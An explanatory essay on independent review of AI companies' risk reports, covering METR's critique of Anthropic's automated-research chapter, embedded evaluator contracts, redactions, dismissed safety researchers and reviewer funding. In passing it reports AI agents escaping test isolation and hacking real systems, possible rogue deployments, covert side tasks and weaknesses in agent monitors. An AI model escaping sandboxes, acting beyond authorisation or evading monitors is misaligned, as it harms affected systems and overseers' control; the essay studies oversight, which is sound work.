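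METR also thought that Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR objected that five had originally answered otherwise. Three had said it was likely and two that it was already possible, and they changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up.

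Private correspondence between METR and Anthropic settled some points and raised new ones. Opus 4.6 had done well on a test of completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the test had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried about undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

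METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February and had a revised report by 3 March. The revision resolved two of METR's eight significant issues, along with six minor ones. For example, in its review of the revised version, METR (2026) no longer objected that Anthropic had looked for the origins of bad goals mainly in reinforcement learning and neglected other stages of training, a problem Anthropic could fix by rewriting. Issues that required new experiments remained, such as how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results. The statement that 0 of 16 employees thought the model met the threshold also remained, although fixing it needed only a longer sentence.

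METR also recommended that Anthropic increase automatic monitoring of Claude Code, the coding tool its staff use, from 10% to nearer 100%, and try to defeat its own monitoring. METR published an exercise of the latter kind on 26 March, two weeks after the review, so that work may already have been under way when the review came out. Whatever Anthropic did about coverage, gaps remained. Thezvi lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the August disclosures.

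### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. METR's May review covers the chapter on automated research and development, which takes up five of the report's more than one hundred pages. AI that can do the work of top research teams could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries. If the AI also had dangerous goals, people could lose control of it. Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model to be very low.

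It argued that Opus 4.6 can't automate AI research because the model can't do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. It also argued that AI research gives an early indication of what models can do in other fields, so Opus 4.6 can't automate those either, and the risk is therefore low for now.

Most of Anthropic's tests were no longer hard enough to support the claim about researchers. On one internal set of research problems, Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum score on most tasks. On another it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's 0.6 cut-off for ruling out an entry-level researcher's ability. So the company turned to the survey, in which it asked 16 technical staff whether, with better tools, Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as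 defined."

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, some details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the survey's problems one by one:

- **A missing answer.** One of the five employees whom Anthropic followed up with never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the answer as a no.
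- **Coarse options.** The lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
- **Selective follow-up.** Anthropic sent clarifying messages only to employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
- **Leading wording.** The title and introduction told staff that the survey would help decide whether the model required Anthropic's next level of safeguards. The key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
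- **Few people.** METR considered the sample of 16 a minor weakness.

The survey's most serious flaw is probably its coarse answer options. Suppose all 16 employees privately thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague by the summer. They would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic would have reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. The result would have been the same if they had all put the chance at one in a thousand. Because the survey can't distinguish between these two cases, it can't support a claim that the risk is very low.

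Better options wouldn't have solved everything, because people may be bad at this kind of estimate. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had cast doubt on whether survey answers on the subject are well calibrated. Anthropic's figures give some support to that doubt, since its respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread is real because they do different jobs, but people who disagree this much about the present may not be reliable about the next three months.

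METR also disputed the argument itself, saying that a model could be dangerous without automating all of AI research. If it wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but said the company needed to argue for this explicitly.

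### Right answer, inadequate evidence

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish that the risk was very low. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of what it had learned since Opus 4.6 was released, including the results of its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field.

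This seems a reasonable way to judge Opus 4.6 in May, but it doesn't justify Anthropic's confidence in February, when nobody had those months of experience. A reviewer also couldn't use it to decide whether to release a new model, because a new model has no record of use. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the harm might have happened during the months that METR was counting as evidence.

The review was also late. When METR published it on 8 May, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly didn't cover. Thezvi describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles.

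METR's grades understate the finding. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is serious enough to make METR disagree with the report's key conclusion. Outside evidence had already persuaded METR of that conclusion, so it graded nothing in the chapter as critical. METR acknowledges that without that evidence it would have demanded much more information and might have called some of the issues critical. A reader who saw only the summary table would find no critical issues and a column that mostly reads "Agree".

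### Comparing METR's two versions

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review. In the original, METR assesses the chapter as it then stood, and in the updated version it assumes that Anthropic will make certain changes.

METR's original and updated reviews differ very little. METR removed one significant issue because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer. It removed a minor one because it expected Anthropic to say that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. The report had left out the word "modest". After these changes, four significant issues and three minor ones remained. The coarse options, the doubts about calibration and both gaps in the argument are still in the updated review. METR recommends that people read the original review.

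Accurately described, the survey found that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't directly answer. An outsider needed access to the correspondence to establish this. Correcting the description doesn't improve the survey itself, however.

METR wrote the updated review in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, so the review also doesn't prove that Anthropic made them. METR promised a further version if changes in the final text materially affected its opinions, and its list of published work doesn't include one. Even if Anthropic made every correction METR expected, the revision corrected how the report described the evidence but added little new evidence.

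### Did the August report take the advice?

Anthropic had a better opportunity to respond in its next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. Parts of that report closely match METR's criticisms.

The clearest example is METR's complaint that Anthropic ignored acceleration short of full automation. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

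METR had also asked for finer-grained evidence about whether models could replace researchers. Thezvi reports that the August document gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. These scores are more informative than a count of people who ticked the lowest box, but they need explaining because Mythos 5 scores below Mythos Preview.

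Anthropic also became less confident in rating the risk from automated research "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a security blog. The commentary notes that the company's best task-based tests of such research had saturated. It treats the rating as unchanged, although the overall verdict in February was "very low". Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the successor to the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". METR's main concern in March was that models' awareness of being tested could undermine the tests. Anthropic's argument about misalignment now includes a specific claim that this awareness undermines them only partly. Thezvi thinks it could undermine them much more.

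METR may have influenced these changes, but Anthropic had its own reasons to make them. Its models had become more capable and its old tests had stopped working, so it would have needed new evidence even without METR's reviews.

The August report had no outside review when it came out. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested one but hadn't. The report did include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

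### Chemical and biological weapons

METR didn't review the February report's two chapters on chemical and biological weapons. In them, Anthropic said there was a very low but not negligible risk that its models would help individuals or small groups obtain known weapons. It said the risk was low for novel weapons, which would require more resources, but with substantial uncertainty.

SecureBio's pilot review covered a chapter of this kind. Its report describes an arrangement in which an assessor sees all the non-public data behind a company's risk determination, gets answers to follow-up questions and then publishes conclusions about the risk. Under its published principles, SecureBio also discloses which model configurations it had access to and says whether that access was insufficient.

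SecureBio has the expertise to review such a chapter, but it would partly be assessing its own work. Anthropic consulted it on the threat models in the February report, and two of the report's virology evaluations came from SecureBio or from a joint effort that included it. SecureBio could still spot a misreported result, but another organisation would be better placed to judge whether these were the right tests.

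The low rating in Anthropic's February chapter depended heavily on safeguards, including filters that check conversations and block dangerous ones, because tests showed that Opus 4.6 knew a great deal about biology and chemistry. In August the company disclosed that it had run contractors' chats without its biological filters for eleven months, a problem that even a good reader of the chapter could easily have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious thing in the new report. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and that it retroactively revised its February rating for known weapons, though not above "low".

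A company may not know that its filters are off, so a reviewer can ask for everything the company knows about them and still miss the problem. To discover it, someone would have had to check which conversations the filters covered. METR's correction about training pressure was easier because Anthropic already had the relevant information and only needed a reason to look at it.

Outside assessment of these risks hasn't become routine either. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, but it disclosed no independent assessment of that judgement.

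### Has an outside finding stopped anything?

No outside finding is publicly known to have by itself stopped a training run or the release of a frontier model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports couldn't have stopped a release, because each came after the model went on sale.

| METR's review | Timing | View of Anthropic's conclusion | Changes to the text | Changes to tests or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
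| October 2025: sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | After release | Agreed | Corrected the account of training pressure on reasoning; addressed many other issues | Anthropic suggested steps to reduce that pressure in future models |
| March 2026: sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Weeks after release | Agreed, partly because of uneventful public use | Settled two of eight significant issues and six minor ones | None clearly caused by the review |
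| May 2026: automated research, Opus 4.6 | Months after release | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | METR expected a corrected survey result and one added word | The August report had new evidence on researcher replacement; METR's influence is unclear |

None of the three reviews is known to have changed a decision. The review of Google DeepMind's case came too late to affect the original decision to use the model. Outsiders may have had more influence than the public record shows, because a company could have cancelled a launch after a private warning without telling anyone. In the cases that are public, the model has usually been released before the review was published.

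Anthropic seems to have responded faster to incidents than to reviews. In the summer of 2026, it discovered that its models had reached the live internet during tests it had meant to isolate, and had broken into real systems. The earliest incident dated from April. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office (2026), Anthropic started checking its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. On 4 August, Britain's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during an AISI test.

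Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, said that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This is the closest Anthropic has publicly come to stopping work after an outside finding. But AISI's finding came from testing a model, not from reviewing an argument, and by then Anthropic had found incidents of its own. The company also planned an independent review by METR, to follow changes it had already begun to make.

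## What may reviewers see, and what may they publish?

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports mostly by reading documents and asking questions. In the autumn of 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let outside reviewers work inside their companies, with access to internal systems and staff. These embedded evaluators can look for things the company didn't think to send. But they first sign a contract, and its terms affect what they can find and what others will hear about it.

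Suppose a reviewer comes to Corvid, the invented developer whose model failed all ten hard hacking exercises. If the agreed *scope* is the March version of the model in a chat window, the reviewer won't assess what customers could do with tools attached. If *access* covers test results but not the underlying logs, the reviewer can't see that Corvid ran 80 exercises and left out 30. An engineer at Corvid knows about the missing 30, but the reviewer can't *interview* her because Corvid allows interviews only with staff it has approved, and it hasn't approved her.

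Even if the reviewer found out, Corvid could use a *redaction right* to delete the passage about it on the ground that its testing methods are a trade secret. Readers would learn that something was missing only if the reviewer had the right to *disclose a redaction*. If Corvid had kept the right to *withdraw* without notice, it could leave before publication, and nobody outside would know that a review had taken place.

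In October 2026 the companies and the evaluators were arguing over terms like these. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that the limits on access and any redactions be public. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on.

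### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may criticise those redactions in public. The highest tier, which includes only METR, has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's.

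Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company will generally try to share these details too, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

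Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in categories the two defined in advance, which Anthropic calls narrow. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. This gives Anthropic some reason to remove little, since a public objection from METR could do more damage than the removed information would have. If the two disagree, readers still have to decide whom to believe without seeing that information.

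Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. Reviewers in its lowest tier don't have that freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, is in this tier, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing a negative review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy the company in the meantime.

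### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the first phase of its own programme. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo announced. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the four organisations are good choices and is glad OpenAI agreed to any of this, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

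Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six of its researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models covertly work against their developers. They will assess four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

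Apollo's researchers get access to selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only the agreed claims and specific models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

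Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how well readers can judge them.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that for a week in June an automatic grader gave a model full marks for answers that concealed errors. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo needs to find the June grading records before it can publish the claim, which it can do only if it has access to that training run. Without them, it may report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

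There is a decent argument for such a rule, since engineers misremember things and a casual remark is poor evidence about a whole company. But employees are most useful to a reviewer when they know something that nobody wrote down, and the reviewer can then publish it only if OpenAI attests to it.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism of the restrictions from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects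 to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more people and can request a statement about things they learned informally.

The other three agreements differ a good deal. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the material it receives. The two have reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after the main stage of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

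| Arrangement | What reviewers examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | Findings without approval; they can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with open conversations with staff; no customer data or privileged material, and architecture only case by case | Findings without approval; Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories, and METR can publicly challenge them |
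| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims, for agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain; staff remarks only with attestation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings as the work goes on |
| OpenAI and METR | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one large training run; probably a second study of monitoring | Detailed terms not publicly known |
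| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Detailed terms not publicly known |

These agreements are too new to have produced much. Three earlier projects, each done under different terms, better show how a contract can affect a finding.

### Four companies and a silent exit

In May 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them hard to stop. METR expected such deployments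 to become considerably harder to stop within months.

The companies had no right to approve this report, an improvement on earlier contracts that required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after they commented.

The companies could, however, leave silently at any point before they had approved the release of any of their non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking what it could disclose. A company could therefore have read METR's findings about itself, disliked them and dropped out, and METR would have said nothing. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others dropped out.

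The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and it didn't mark where. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to the conclusions. That assurance is useful to readers who trust METR's judgement of importance, which METR calls subjective.

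METR was also unusually frank about pressure that wasn't in any contract. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this affected both the silent exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the general problem as a lopsided power dynamic in the absence of uniform rules. METR stands by its conclusions. It's hard to think of a commercial reason to invent a finding that agents could plausibly start rogue deployments, so that conclusion is probably safe from this bias. METR's findings are much less helpful for judging which of the four companies was worst prepared.

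### Three weeks at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

Reuters reported in October that METR and Redwood had found several new weaknesses in the systems that monitor and restrict OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected the safeguards it used. METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes.

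OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, as the parties had agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. In some earlier work, METR and Redwood had been free to disclose redactions on their own, but they weren't this time. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Of the three projects, this one had the best reason for secrecy. A detailed account of a weakness in a monitoring system could help an attacker, or an AI agent that reads it. That justifies withholding the 61 pages, but it hardly justifies the rule against disclosing redactions, because knowing that OpenAI had removed, say, two paragraphs would barely help an attacker. The rule leaves readers unable to judge how complete even the summary is. The fixes also went unverified, though reviewers could have checked them in a short return visit.

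### The missing evidence about acceleration

METR's longest investigation, at Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's development of AI, the subject of the chapter METR had criticised in May. This time METR saw data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and the company's own analyses, and it interviewed staff.

METR's report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for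 about 80% of it.

The access clearly improved the answer. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included models that the public couldn't use. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the released models could still argue that the underlying rate hadn't changed. METR could also discount more dramatic-sounding evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff estimated in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's speed.

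METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Nobody outside the company could have established this without seeing the private data.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and did, telling readers that they would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. It also added a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss, as it explains in the part of the report reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some redactions were hard to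 describe without revealing the redacted information.

The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within the next 12 months. This may be the most consequential conclusion in the report, since it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR changed its view of bottlenecks several times during the work and said it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so other experts can't check for anything METR might have missed. The estimate that progress had doubled is easier to check, because METR could at least publish the index figures and their uncertainty.

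### Is the redaction justified?

Anthropic said it withheld what was driving the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, argued that helping others go faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had probably got the tradeoff right. Anthropic also argues for confidentiality more generally because malicious people could exploit some details of its safety work.

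Companies also worry that evaluators might take secrets to a competitor. METR has tried to address this concern with six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its own staff (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

Critics object that the evidence reviewers need is often what companies need to keep secret. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what a reviewer needs to assess a model's risks. If a new training method has doubled the pace of progress, for example, a description of the method would prove METR's claim but also let rivals copy it. The company deciding what to cut also has a commercial interest in that decision. Anthropic, for instance, was planning to sell shares to the public later that same month.

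McCandlish's argument about rivals is a strong reason to hide how Anthropic got faster, but a weaker reason to hide evidence of how much faster it got or whether the acceleration will last. Without the redacted text, we can't tell how much of it was of each kind. In Anthropic's favour, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, including the unwelcome one that the August report had understated the problem, and there is no sign that Anthropic's redactions hid any of them.

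A reviewer can also be checked without publication. In Homewood and colleagues' most thorough design for compliance reviews, the reviewer gives a summary to the public and the details to selected bodies. A second team with access to the same 100 pages could have reported whether it agreed with METR about bottlenecks without revealing anything to rivals.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel able to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine internal records of that incident, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical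 contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with third-party researchers.

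OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but it didn't say publicly what else had happened. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, though these outsiders had no special access to OpenAI's evidence.

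Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to answer METR's questions will handle confidential material every day, and without a clear written rule, he and his employer may disagree in good faith about which answers revealed too much. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, colleagues who don't know what they did wrong can't know how to avoid it, so their safest course is to tell reviewers as little as possible.

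OpenAI's list of approved employees may help a little, since the people on it know they are allowed to talk to Apollo. It doesn't help an employee who notices a problem but isn't on the list. She can approach Apollo, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before she can explain the problem.

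## Who chooses and pays the reviewers?

A reviewer who might lose a client, or the access that the client grants, has a reason to tell the public less than they know, similar to the reason an employee who might lose her job may tell a reviewer less. How strong the reviewer's reason is depends on who chose them and who pays them.

### The present market

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that perhaps only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. Donors have become much more generous since 2024. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic programme. METR received $13.6 million in contributions that year, according to CNBC (2026). In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71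 million in six months. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the $71 million isn't directly comparable with the 2024 contributions.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Fewer than 50 full-time | About $71 million in commitments, February to August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Generally the clients it works for | About 15 to 20 in January 2026 | Not public |
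| Vals AI, a for-profit firm that builds tests of AI models | Investors, among others | About 30, up from 8 at the start of 2026 | $40 million funding round in August 2026 |
| Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business | Anthropic, for its embedded work there | Not public | Not public |
| Britain's AISI | The British government | Over 100 technical staff in January 2026 | £66 million a year |

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests. It also depends on the companies to grant it access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their findings to protect future access. METR has acknowledged some of this pressure in its own work.

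Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the company generally asks clients for a fair market price until the field finds a better arrangement. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a client stay out of that client's evaluation. These rules address the more obvious conflicts, but an evaluator that depends on fees will still want its clients to hire it again.

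Anthropic pays Faculty directly and says it does so because the work is urgent. In the same announcement, the company says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

The developer usually chooses the reviewers, whoever pays them. Anthropic decided which evaluators belong in its three tiers, and OpenAI selected its four embedded assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Because donors fund METR, a developer that dislikes its findings can't cut its pay, but the developer can still invite a different evaluator next time.

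### How the client gets a better report

Suppose Corvid asks two firms to review its safety case. The first proposes to rerun the hacking exercises with tools attached, which would take six weeks and might produce a worse score. The second would accept Corvid's existing score of zero out of ten and charge less because it has less work to do. Corvid picks the second firm. Nobody has paid a bribe or lied, but other reviewers who want Corvid's business can see that it chose the less demanding review.

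Finance has two examples of reviewers paid by the companies whose work they reviewed. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade bundles of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another.

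These cases don't prove that payment caused the bad judgement, since an auditor can be incompetent no matter who pays. Better evidence comes from a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. The strongest evidence comes from India, where researchers changed the payment system for some factories and left it alone for others.

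### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. The system worked badly, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

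The system looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The state pollution board could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and it could close a plant that failed to submit an audit.

Working with the board, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

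- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Pooled pay.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
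- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also sent engineers to re-check some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant were between 75% and 100% of the limit, which would make a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean.

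Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from attracting more honest people.

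Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste, at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, a change of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. Air pollution fell by less, and that drop could be due to chance. Part of the average difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

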